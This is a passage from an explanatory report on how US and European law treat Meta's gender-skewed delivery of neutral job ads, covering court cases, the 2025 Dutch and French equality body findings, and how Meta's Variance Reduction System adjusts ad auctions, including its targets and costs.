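Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi reply that a newspaper prints the same page for everyone, whereas Facebook works out who is looking for a job, chooses which of them will see an employer's ad, and sends them to the employer's website to apply. They also cite *Morrow v. Mississippi Publishers*, a federal ruling from 1972, when newspapers still ran separate "Male" and "Female" job columns. The court held that a newspaper could be an employment agency if it took an active part in sorting the ads. The EEOC's guidance makes the same distinction between newspapers that control discriminatory listings and those that merely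 print them.

Facebook has more control over who sees a job ad than the newspaper did, because a woman in 1972 could still read the men's column. But sorting ads is not obviously the same as procuring employees, and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. Imana and colleagues consider it unclear whether Title VII applies to ad platforms.

State laws may offer a way around the problem. Many forbid anyone to aid and abet an employer's discrimination, and some define "employer" to include those who act on an employer's behalf. But an aiding claim normally requires that the employer broke the law, which is hard to show when the employer's ad was neutral.

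### Which kind of discrimination?

Under Title VII, the truck drivers allege disparate treatment, disparate impact and discriminatory advertising. Each claim requires them to prove something different.

A disparate treatment claim requires showing that Meta treated women differently because of their sex. Those bringing the claim cite a Facebook help page that listed age and gender among the factors the company could use to choose ads. Their strongest support from a court is the California Court of Appeal's September 2023 decision in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman looking for life insurance, sued because Facebook had not shown her several insurance ads. She alleged that advertisers had excluded women or older people from some of the ads, and that the delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when advertisers had not.

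Liapes sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by businesses. Except for disability claims, it covers only intentional discrimination. Facebook argued that its tools were neutral and at most had unequal effects. The court disagreed, because a system that uses gender to decide who sees an ad is not neutral on its face. It also held that a skew in delivery could be evidence of intent.

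The ruling allowed Liapes to continue her case but did not establish that Facebook had discriminated. At that stage, the court had to assume that her account of the algorithm was true.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE 2023) objected that the ruling came close to making platforms liable for any skew. It argued that with so many ads, users and auctions, some correlation between delivery and gender is probably inevitable, even if nobody intends to exclude anyone. This is a fair objection to treating skew alone as proof of intent, but Liapes also alleged that gender was an input. That allegation might be harder to make about a recent job ad if Meta has removed gender from its models for US job ads, as it said in 2023 it was working to do. A plaintiff claiming disparate treatment would then probably have to show that Meta chose proxies because they stood in for gender.

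A disparate impact claim does not require intent, so it suits a skew caused by interests or prices better than a claim of intentional discrimination does. The claimant has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused the disparity. A case about college ads suggests that a delivery algorithm can count as such a practice. In the *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025), the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, accuses Meta of disproportionately showing for-profit colleges' ads to Black users and public colleges' ads to white users. In July 2025, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* let the case go ahead, including the impact claim under the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act.

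The advertising claim relies on Title VII's ban on job ads "indicating any preference" based on sex. The mechanic ad's wording indicated no preference, so the truck drivers argue that choosing its audience by gender indicated one. The Justice Department took this view of housing ads in 2018, when it told a court that a violation "can occur through the choice of who receives an ad". In the college case, Meta wanted the court to apply a local rule against ads that indicate a refusal to serve someone. The judge held that the rule did not apply because the Equal Rights Center was complaining about who saw the ads, not what the ads indicated. That ruling helped the Equal Rights Center, but the same reading of Title VII would undermine the truck drivers' advertising claim.

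### What can excuse a skew?

Title VII lets an employer prefer one sex when being that sex is a genuine requirement of the job, known as a "bona fide occupational qualification". Imana and colleagues describe this exception more broadly, as covering any requirement necessary to do the job, and expect platforms to argue that skewed delivery reflects differences in qualifications. A requirement such as a lorry licence fits more naturally under the business necessity defence, which can justify a job-related practice that has a disparate impact.

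The Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* illustrates both defences. The law firm Benesch cites it as a typical impact case because the court rejected minimum height and weight rules for prison guards that kept out many women. The court also let Alabama reserve some guard jobs in its men's maximum-security prisons for men.

Few job ads would qualify for the exception based on sex. A business necessity defense is more promising for a platform. It could argue that employers need applicants at a reasonable cost and that predicting who will apply helps provide them. The claimant could answer that predicting who will click has little to do with who can do the job. The paired ads for similar jobs support that answer, since differences in qualifications seem unlikely to explain all of the skew on Facebook.

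Profit is not a defence to discrimination under California's Unruh Act. The California court accepted that Facebook might have a legitimate interest in showing people relevant ads, but a business may treat customers differently only on the basis of conditions that anyone could meet, such as having a coupon. Eric Goldman's blog post *Does California’s Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023) criticises the court for treating the publication of ads like the sale of goods, and for ignoring that insurers routinely set life insurance prices by age and gender. The pricing point is much less relevant to jobs, since an employer cannot normally offer women lower pay for being women.

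### Does Section 230 protect the choice of viewers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If an employer writes an illegal job ad, Section 230 may therefore protect the platform that carries it. The dispute is over whether Section 230 also protects the platform's decision about who sees a lawful ad.

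The platforms' best argument is that publishing is largely deciding what to show to whom. Without the employer's ad, a platform would have nothing to deliver and there would be no claim. If the employer asked it to find likely applicants, the platform can also argue that it was following instructions. Imana and colleagues note that Section 230 might then protect the platform, though they also see an argument that Section 230 gives no immunity from Title VII.

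Courts have rejected Facebook's defence in three recent cases, for different reasons. In *Vargas v. Facebook*, a case about targeting tools for housing ads, a federal appeals court held in June 2023 that Facebook could be partly responsible for creating the unlawful content. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the decision could discourage innovative uses of algorithms. The California court reasoned similarly in *Liapes*, comparing Facebook to a flat-sharing website that required users to state the sex they preferred in a flatmate and then used the answers to decide which listings people saw.

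In the college case, the court held that Section 230 covers only harm that comes from the content itself. A college ad is harmless, so the alleged harm came from steering it to users by race. The court therefore didn't need to find that Meta had helped to create any of the content.

This reasoning suits job ads better. A mechanic ad has the same text whether men or women see it, so Facebook's choice of viewers hardly amounts to helping write it. The reasoning would also still apply if Meta stopped using gender as an input, whereas the California court relied heavily on the allegation that Facebook used age and gender. But it comes from a trial court, and the judge noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had settled the issue.

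### The federal retreat in 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they create liability for disparate impact, the National Law Review reports. The EEOC acted on the order that September. According to an internal memo described in Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), staff had until September 30 to close almost all charges based only on unintentional discrimination, and until October 31 to send the workers letters allowing them to sue. Workers had 90 days after receiving a letter to sue, so for most the deadline passed around the end of January 2026.

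The order left in place the ban on unjustified disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII, and workers can still sue under it at their own expense. But they have lost an agency that could investigate for them. This loss matters more for ad delivery than for most kinds of discrimination, because only the platform knows which inputs it used and who saw each ad. A private claimant usually has to persuade a court to let the case proceed before she can demand records of this. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the EEOC has cut many of its statisticians and labour economists, whose work is critical to cases about unintentional discrimination by software. A worker sued the EEOC in October 2025 for closing her charge.

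The memo did not require the EEOC to close the truck drivers' charge, because charges that allege both treatment and impact may continue. The charge was still pending in December 2023, when AARP (2023) announced that lawyers from its foundation, which represents older people, had joined the case. No outcome appears to have become public since. If the EEOC is still investigating, it now has little reason to pursue the impact claim, so the drivers would have to rely on evidence that Meta used gender itself.

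### What binds Meta in late 2026

The 2022 settlement was to last four years from court approval, and the Department of Justice gave June 27, 2026 as the last day of court oversight. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension, so Meta is presumably no longer required to run the Variance Reduction System on housing ads. The department also promised not to sue Meta under the Fair Housing Act over the same practices while the agreement lasted. The department is now free to sue over later conduct, though a case based on impact would conflict with the president's order.

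The settlement never imposed a legal duty for job ads, so its expiry removed none. But extending the system to job ads was relatively easy while Meta had to run it for housing ads, and Meta no longer has that reason to keep it. Meta does not seem to have said whether it still uses the system for either kind of ad. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, Meta's rules for advertisers still put job ads in a special category in September 2026. Those rules cover what advertisers must declare and whom they can target, so they don't show how Meta delivers the ads.

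State and local law is now the more likely basis for a new case. The truck drivers' charge lists anti-discrimination laws from 29 states, New York City and the District of Columbia, and relies on those with provisions equivalent to Title VII's, including its ban on disparate impact. The president's order covers enforcement by federal agencies and does not stop anyone from suing under these laws. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* presents the college case as a model for such suits, partly because the case combines civil rights law with consumer protection law. The Equal Rights Center argues that Meta misled Black users by telling them it chose ads for relevance when it chose them partly by race. A woman who was not shown job ads could make a similar argument about gender. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, and no later ruling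 in the case appears to be public.

### What an employer risks

An employer who bought a neutral ad is in a much safer position than the employers the EEOC faulted in 2019, who had chosen to exclude women or older people. No US court appears to have held an employer liable for a skew it did not ask for.

A recent California case is also reassuring for advertisers. Shah, a 37-year-old man, sued Woodbury University, alleging that it had limited its Facebook ads to women aged 18 to 24 and so helped Facebook discriminate against him. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn’t Get Wanted (?) Ads* (2025), he lost on appeal because he had also alleged that Facebook would use age and gender to deliver the ads whatever audience the university chose. The court concluded that the university's choice therefore could not have been substantial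 help. An employer that targeted its ads at everyone should have an even stronger defence. But the result depended on how Shah, who had no lawyer, had described Facebook's system, and the case was not about jobs or Title VII.

Employers still face some risk because claims against the platforms can rest on violations by employers. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi say that Facebook aids violations by employers, who have their own duty not to cause discriminatory advertising. They also mention pending charges against employers that relied on Facebook's delivery algorithm. A claimant could challenge an employer's practice of recruiting only through Facebook ads aimed at likely applicants, arguing that it keeps women from hearing about vacancies. The EEOC is now unlikely to take up a case based only on disparate impact, but a worker could still bring one.

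The practice would be hardest to defend if the employer had seen from Facebook's reports that nearly all the ad's viewers were men and had advertised nowhere else. In *United States v. Real Estate One*, a 1977 housing case, a federal court found that a company had steered buyers by race. The company had advertised in papers read mainly by one racial group without "counter-balancing advertisements" in papers read mainly by another, although it also used papers with a general readership. It had chosen the papers itself, so the comparison with an employer on Facebook is only partial. But an employer who also advertises where women will see the vacancy would have a better defense against a claim, and probably more female applicants.

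## What the Dutch and French equality bodies decided

Complaints about the delivery of job ads have progressed further in Europe than in the United States. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) each found that Meta discriminated by sex in choosing who saw job ads on Facebook. Both are equality bodies, public institutions that examine discrimination complaints. Their decisions do not bind Meta, but they appear to be the first official findings in Europe that a platform can break equality law by delivering a neutral job ad unevenly.

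### Indirect discrimination in EU law

The main EU law on sex discrimination at work is Directive 2006/54/EC, which covers access to jobs, including recruitment. It bans direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

Software can also discriminate indirectly. *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique* (Lütz, 2026) gives the example of a hiring score that falls if a candidate has worked part-time, taken family leave or earned little in the past.

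In ad delivery, the neutral practice is choosing viewers by predicted engagement, and the disadvantage is a smaller chance of hearing about a vacancy. A platform could probably show that it has a legitimate aim, since most people would rather see ads that interest them. It would also have to show that its predictions identify the people who would want the job, and that no less skewed method would work about as well. Meta is likely to find this last point the hardest to show, because it has run a system to reduce such skews in job ads in the United States since 2023.

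Direct discrimination has far fewer defences. The main one, as in the United States, is that the job genuinely requires someone of a particular sex.

The directive also divides the burden of proof. The complainant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate, for example by showing that the practice was justified. If it cannot, it loses, even if nobody has established exactly what caused the disadvantage.

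The EU's Court of Justice has made the first step easier for people who lack data. Lütz lists two such cases. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could help to establish a presumption of discrimination. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), it held that a university researcher did not have to produce statistics on the workers affected by a rule if she could not easily get the figures.

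A directive binds governments, so complaints against companies rely on the national laws that put it into effect. The directive does not mention advertising platforms, which leaves open whether job discrimination law covers Meta at all, a question also disputed in the United States.

### The Netherlands, February 2025

In 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, asked the Institute to decide whether Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by gender and age. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, they called the delivery algorithm a "black box" because Meta does not publish how it works. They therefore relied on its output, the nearly single-sex audiences in Global Witness's tests.

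The Institute issued Opinion 2025-17 on February 18, 2025, about Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann. The Institute nevertheless applied Dutch law to ads shown to users in the Netherlands.

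The Institute classed offering job ads on Facebook as a "service" under Dutch equal treatment law, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants. Anyone who provides a service has a duty not to discriminate, so the law applied to Meta whether or not it was an employer or an employment agency.

According to MediaLaws' summary, Meta accepted that gender data can be part of the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. Bannor goes further, saying Meta accepted at the hearing that the algorithm uses data such as age, interests, location and gender to determine who sees which ads. Because Bannor represents one side, MediaLaws' weaker account is safer to rely on. Neither account shows how much gender changed the predictions, and the tests of Facebook's audience tools suggest that removing gender data would leave most of a skew.

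The Institute was concerned that an algorithm trained on clicks can form a biased picture of a user and reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. The test results had established a presumption of indirect discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut it, so the Institute could reach its finding without proof that the algorithm had done this.

The Institute also held that, because equal treatment law serves a general interest, Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping, investigate how far it occurs, and take measures to neutralise it. Meta had not shown that it was doing so.

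The Institute did not uphold the complaint of age discrimination, although Bannor says the tests showed that Facebook favoured some age groups over others. Bannor does not give the Institute's reasons, but the result suggests that the Institute did not treat every uneven audience as unlawful.

In *Breeze*, an earlier opinion from 2023, the Institute held that a dating app company would not be discriminating if it took measures to stop its algorithm from disadvantaging users with dark skin or non-Dutch origins. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) discusses the opinion. The opinion concerned race and dating, but it would make it harder for Meta to argue that Dutch equality law prevents it from reducing a gender skew.

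### France, October 2025

Global Witness and two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, filed the French complaint. The Défenseur des droits ruled on October 10, 2025, in a decision addressed to Meta Ireland and Facebook France. It found that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this was indirect discrimination. The quoted translation is from HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*.

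The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) appears to summarise the same case, as decision 2025-182, without naming the platform. Women made up 94% of the people who saw an ad for a job in early childhood care, and men made up 85% of those who saw an ad for a pilot. Earlier reports of the French tests put the men's share for the pilot ad at 75%, so the Défenseur may have used a different run of the ad.

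French law defines indirect discrimination much as the directive does, so statistics on how a practice affects different groups can be evidence of it. The Défenseur considered these test results, together with existing research on discrimination by algorithms, enough to presume indirect sex discrimination.

It found that both sexes were disadvantaged, because each was less likely to see ads for jobs done mostly by the other. Women could lose further if the jobs they missed paid better. On this reasoning, Meta could not defend itself by pointing out that its system also made men less likely to see ads for some jobs.

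In another 2025 case, the Défenseur asked researchers to analyse the algorithms of a French platform that pays people for small online tasks. They found that workers could lose points, and therefore income, because of opaque ratings. The summary of the job ads decision describes no similar analysis, so that decision is better evidence that the skew existed than of how Facebook's system produced it.

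The Défenseur recommended that the platform take the measures needed to guarantee that job ads were non-discriminatory, and gave it three months. Meta rejected the finding on November 4. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a spokesperson said, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

### Why the neutral ads counted against Meta

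The neutral ads helped the complainants in the European cases, because the skew could not have come from Global Witness's targeting. Both bodies examined Facebook's delivery of the ads and held Meta responsible for it. In the United States, by contrast, a neutral ad can protect Meta from a claim that it aided an employer's discrimination.

Meta's ban on gender targeting therefore did not answer the complaints. Its other public defence was that it tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. To justify the practice, Meta would also have needed evidence that its method was necessary to achieve that aim.

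The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) tells employers in its guide *Recruiter of computer?* that they are responsible if the algorithms they use to recruit discriminate, even by accident. An employer that relies on Facebook to find applicants could therefore face a complaint too.

Both bodies called the discrimination "indirect", which is slightly odd if gender was one of the system's inputs. Lowering a woman's chance of seeing an ad because her profile lists her as a woman looks like direct discrimination, for which Meta would have almost no defence. The Défenseur's phrase "because of their gender" would also fit direct discrimination. But the Dutch complainants had asked about indirect discrimination, which is easier to establish from outside the company because it depends on results.

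Proxies make it harder to distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Parviainen, 2024) identifies uncertainty about proxies and job applicants' difficulty in proving their case as the two main obstacles to claims of direct discrimination. EU courts treat a criterion as direct discrimination if it is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. Following a football club is not linked to sex that closely, since many women do it. A skew caused by thousands of such habits therefore fits indirect discrimination better, and the two decisions would still be relevant if Meta deleted gender from its models.

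The Dutch body set out a process Meta must follow, looking for stereotyping and counteracting it, while the French body recommended a result, that job ads not discriminate. Neither body specified what share of an ad's viewers should be women, so Meta could comply in good faith and still disagree with the complainants about what that share should be.

### Is a handful of test ads enough?

Meta could argue that a few test ads, with no control for interest or qualifications, cannot show an unjustified disadvantage. For example, women are probably fewer than 15% of qualified pilots in France. If so, the audience for the French pilot ad, which was 15% women, had at least as high a share of women as the profession. The same problem applies to the childcare ad, since few men have trained for that work.

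However, showing an ad to an audience that matches a profession's gender split can still be unfair to the women in that profession. Suppose Facebook has 50,000 eligible men, 90 of them pilots, and 50,000 eligible women, 10 of them pilots. It shows the ad to 8,500 men and 1,500 women without knowing who is a pilot. A male pilot then has a 17% chance of seeing the ad and a female pilot has a 3% chance, even though women make up 15% of viewers and only 10% of pilots.

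Meta could answer this by showing that its system identifies pilots, or people who want to become pilots, and reaches the men and women among them at similar rates. Global Witness could not test that because only Meta holds the necessary records.

If complainants had to rule out every innocent explanation, a company could avoid liability by keeping its system secret. EU law therefore requires them only to present facts from which discrimination can reasonably be inferred, and then shifts the burden of proof to the company. Meta's delivery system showed one neutral ad to an audience that was 94% women and another to an audience that was 85% men, which seems to meet that standard. Global Witness had made a similar case in the United Kingdom in 2021, when the barrister Schona Jolly advised that its results gave rise to "a strong suspicion" that Facebook had broken the Equality Act.

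The legal conclusion that Meta failed to rebut a presumption of discrimination does not measure how much of the skew was unjustified. Results for a handful of stereotyped jobs are also weak evidence about ads for accountants or shop managers. And if equality bodies presumed discrimination from every small difference, platforms would have to defend almost every ad, since few audiences divide evenly. The decisions are more convincing as grounds for requiring Meta to investigate and explain its results than as evidence that Facebook generally delivers job ads unlawfully.

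The American paired-ad audit of 2021 gives the bodies' conclusion some independent support on qualifications, though not on interest.

### Findings without orders

Neither body can force Meta to change its algorithm. The Dutch Institute's opinions are not legally binding, although HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reported that the Institute had "ordered" a change. The complainants could take the case to a Dutch civil court, which could consider the opinion but would not have to follow it.

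The Défenseur also states that its decisions are not binding. But if a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can formally instruct it to act by a certain date. If the company ignores that too, the Défenseur can publish a special report naming it in France's official journal. It can also obtain information from private companies and give its analysis to judges. In 2025, 120 of its 268 decisions were submissions to courts, so a lawsuit against Meta could draw on its work.

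### What followed in 2026

The French deadline, counted from the date of the decision, was January 10, 2026. The Défenseur's annual report, published that April, describes the recommendation but mentions neither a response from the platform nor a formal instruction to act. In the October interview, Bannor described the Dutch opinion as a precedent and mentioned no change to Facebook's ad delivery and no later court case. These sources may leave out some developments, so they are weak evidence that Meta changed nothing.

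In 2023, the campaigners also complained to the French and Dutch data protection authorities, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. These complaints could have stronger consequences because EU data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly, and regulators can impose large fines. Bannor says the Dutch opinion noted that processing must not lead to discrimination. Bannor mentioned the complaints in October but reported no outcome.

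The European Commission could also act under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and to consider how their advertising systems affect those risks. The Commission can fine a platform that fails to do this. An equality body's finding would be useful evidence in such a case, but it would not settle whether Meta had assessed and reduced the risk adequately.

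A court order has much more force, as a Dutch case about news feeds shows. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta under the Digital Services Act over users' control of what Facebook and Instagram recommend to them, and a court ordered Meta to change its apps. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in January, then withdrew all but its procedural objections the day before the hearing. On March 10, the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, but the changes remain in place for users in the Netherlands. The case did not concern ads or discrimination, so it offers little guidance on whether a court would agree with the Institute about job ads.

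The EU's AI Act could eventually make such cases easier to investigate. It classes systems intended for placing targeted job ads as high-risk, although Meta might argue that its delivery system is a general advertising tool. Companies that supply high-risk systems must examine their data for bias. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documents and, in some cases, have the system tested. But in March 2026, the European Parliament backed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. Lütz adds that the proposed reform of the act would also reduce those bodies' powers.

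## What corrections achieve and what they cost

The Dutch equality body told Meta to counteract stereotyping in its ad delivery but did not say how. Meta already had a tool that might do this, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it had built under the 2022 settlement of the US housing case. VRS changes an ad's bids while it runs so that its viewers come to resemble the people eligible to see it. Researchers and advertisers have tried other corrections, such as buying separate campaigns for men and women. These methods act on different causes of skew, and most raise the cost of reaching people.

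### How VRS moves showings

VRS compares two proportions. The eligible ratio describes the people who could see the ad, and the delivery ratio describes the showings so far. For men, they are:

eligible ratio = ads of any kind shown to eligible men in the past 30 days ÷ ads of any kind shown to all eligible users in the past 30 days

delivery ratio = this ad's impressions to men ÷ all this ad's impressions

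Meta calls the gap between them the variance, which is unrelated to the statistical term. For gender, the formula is:

variance = ½ × (|men's eligible ratio − men's delivery ratio| + |women's eligible ratio − women's delivery ratio|)

Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each make up 50% of the baseline, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. The formula halves the total because moving one impression from a woman to a man narrows both gaps. For an ad with 1,000 impressions, moving 100 from women to men would reduce the variance to zero.

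Meta can't undo an impression, so VRS changes who sees the ad next. According to Meta, the ad first runs uncorrected for a set number of impressions. Meta then counts those impressions by gender, adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, and calculates the variance. During the next batch of impressions, a small model called the controller decides in each auction whether to change the ad's bid. Meta then measures the variance again and repeats the process until the ad stops running.

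The controller acts through a multiplier in the auction formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate × VRS multiplier + quality score

In the garage example, the job ad was worth 4.0 cents in an auction for a man and 3.2 cents in an auction for a woman. A multiplier of 1.25 would raise its value for the woman to 4.0 cents, and a multiplier of 0.8 would lower its value for the man to 3.2 cents.

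The controller receives the user's embedding and whether women have so far had too many or too few of the ad's impressions, but not the user's gender. Meta trained it in simulated auctions, rewarding it when the bids it raised led to showings for the under-served gender. It therefore had to learn which embeddings tend to belong to women, using the same kind of behavioural proxies that can cause skew. If a mechanic ad has gone mostly to men, a woman whose habits are mostly typical of men may become less likely to see it, because the controller could treat her as a man.

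A second controller does the same for estimated race. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* describes a design in which the system raises a bid only if both controllers select an increase. Meta tested one version that otherwise left the bid unchanged and another that otherwise lowered it. In a two-week live test, the first version cut the share of housing ads with a gender variance above 10% by 54%, and the second by 76%. If 20 in every 100 ads had been above 10%, about nine would have remained above it with the first version and five with the second.

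VRS responds to the skew itself, so it can act on skew caused by predictions, prices or chance. It has fewer chances to act when an ad gets few impressions. In Meta's example, the system takes a measurement after every 15 impressions. An ad with 15,000 impressions would have 1,000 batches, but an ad with 150 would have only ten, the first of them uncorrected. A small employer's job ad may therefore finish before VRS has much effect.

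### What the targets allow

The settlement did not require Meta to remove all variance. The Justice Department's web page on the case dates the agreement on targets to January 2023. For gender, Meta had to keep these shares of its housing ads within each limit:

| Gender variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 90.2% of ads | 91.7% of ads |
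| At most 5% | 78.3% of ads | 84.5% of ads |

The ad in the example above, with 40% of its impressions going to men, would just meet the 10% limit, although women received one and a half times as many impressions as men. An ad shown to few people can miss the stricter 5% limit by chance. If a platform treated men and women identically, an ad shown to 300 different people would still have a gender variance above 5% about 7% of the time. With 1,000 people, this would almost never happen.

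Every ad counts equally towards the targets, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could therefore meet the targets while leaving its largest ads uncorrected. They illustrate this with about 33,000 US political ads that had 1.3 billion impressions. The race target allowed 19% of large ads to exceed the 10% limit. If those were the biggest 19% of the political ads, they would account for 79% of the impressions. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this, but they recommend setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

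Guidehouse, the firm that checked Meta's figures, had no disaggregated data for the reporting period, so it supplemented its analysis with a synthetic dataset representing ten days of housing ads. The synthetic data could help Guidehouse test the calculations, but not whether Meta had counted real viewers correctly.

The targets never applied to job ads.

### The same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside the company by running each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad and once without the label. The label switches VRS on. None of the ads were actually for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and aimed for clicks. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they would not compete with each other. Six ads, three pairs of audiences, and separate tests for gender and race gave 36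 comparisons.

VRS produced the clearest improvement by race. Without it, the variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Most of the gender gaps were already small, so VRS had little to correct, though it reduced some further. These results are good evidence that VRS can change who sees an ad, but weak evidence about how well it would correct a mechanic ad shown almost entirely to men.

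The correction also seemed weaker when the researchers labelled an ad as a job ad than when they labelled it as a housing ad. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair-product ad with no label, 55–60% with the employment or credit label, and 43–44% with the housing label, which was close to the estimated baseline of 42%. This test used one ad and measured only race, but it gives reason to doubt that Meta corrected job ads as strongly as housing ads. Imana and colleagues call on Meta to publish its targets for job and credit ads.

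On average, VRS also reduced the number of people the ads reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, because spending a fixed budget on 9.82% fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%.

The figures may overstate the cost of VRS. Meta was also removing gender and other sensitive inputs from its models for such ads, so labeling an ad as housing may have made predictions less accurate as well as turning on VRS, and either change could have raised the cost. The figures also cover the correction of race and gender skew together, and most of the skew in these ads was by race, so they are a poor guide to the cost of correcting gender skew alone.

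### Levelling down

A correction can make an audience more equal by showing the ad to fewer people in the group that had been seeing it most. This is called levelling down if nobody else gains. In the garage example, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women online, three different corrections would all produce an audience that is half women:

| Correction | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad | Total |
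|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Lower the ad's value for men to 3.2 cents | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Change its value for both to 3.6 cents | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Raise its value for women to 4.0 cents | 840 | 840 | 1,680 |

VRS would give all three corrected audiences the same perfect score. But the first correction shows the ad to 680 fewer men without reaching any more women, while the last shows it to 680 more women without reducing the number of men. The last is best for job seekers, but someone has to pay for the additional showings.

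Imana and colleagues found levelling down in practice with the hair-product ad. In all three gender comparisons, VRS reduced both the number of men and the number of women who saw the ad. The same happened to Black and white users in one of the three race comparisons.

One reason may be the way VRS changes bids. In the version that can lower bids, the system raises a bid only when both controllers favour raising it, and otherwise lowers it. If each controller favoured raising the bid half the time, independently of the other, the system would raise a quarter of bids and lower three quarters. The size of the changes also matters. Meta chose an upward multiplier large enough to move a housing ad to the top in about 40% of past auctions, and a downward one large enough to move it to the bottom in about 85%. Meta may have changed these settings since, and the outside test could not isolate their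 effect.

### Who pays

A platform could also build the requirement into the auction. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019), cited by Imana and colleagues, proposes fairness constraints on ad auctions so that different groups have balanced exposure to an ad. For the garage, a constraint might require that women receive at least half of the showings. The platform could meet it by adding 0.4 cents to the ad's score in auctions for women and subtracting 0.4 cents in auctions for men. The ad's score would then be 3.6 cents in every auction, and it would still get 1,000 showings.

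The correction has a cost because the ad with the highest value no longer always wins. The garage's ad would beat some more valuable ads in auctions for women and lose to some less valuable ones in auctions for men. If rival ads follow the same bell curve as before, the total value of the ads shown would fall by about 2%, or roughly $1.50 over 2,000 auctions. The loss would be larger if men's and women's predicted click rates differed more.

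If the platform treats the added 0.4 cents as a credit, it bears the loss. If it raises the garage's real bid instead, the garage pays more. Like VRS, this kind of constraint can correct a skew caused by either predictions or prices. It could be more predictable than VRS because the platform would set each ad's required balance in advance, but the platform would need to know or estimate users' gender.

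Simulations by Baumann and colleagues suggest that how the cost is split affects job seekers as well as companies. According to Imana and colleagues' summary of them, fairness measures can lead to levelling down unless the platform shares the cost. One safeguard is to forbid solutions that reduce an ad's total impressions, which would rule out the audience of 320 in the table above. The settlement had no such rule. Imana and colleagues suggest adding one, or changing how Meta prices job, housing and credit ads so that the company bears part of the cost.

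If advertisers pay the whole cost of correction, some may leave. Meta warns that if one platform restricts its ads, advertisers will switch to another without such safeguards, which would move the skew rather than reduce it. This is a reasonable argument for applying the same rules to every platform. It is also a reason for Meta to absorb some of the cost, since employers have less reason to leave if correction does not raise the price of their ads.

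### Impressions and an uneven baseline

Even without levelling down, VRS could balance an ad's impressions by showing it repeatedly to the same few women. Imana and colleagues therefore recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached.

The baseline can also be uneven before delivery starts. The researchers uploaded lists with equal numbers of men and women for their test, but Facebook matched more of the women to accounts. The matched audience was about 45% men and 55% women. Impressions of the ads with VRS had about the same split, so VRS had worked by Meta's measure.

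VRS can't correct a skew that comes from an employer's targeting, because the targeting defines its baseline. If an employer aims an ad at people interested in trucks, and 41% of them are women, VRS will count an audience of about 41% women as balanced.

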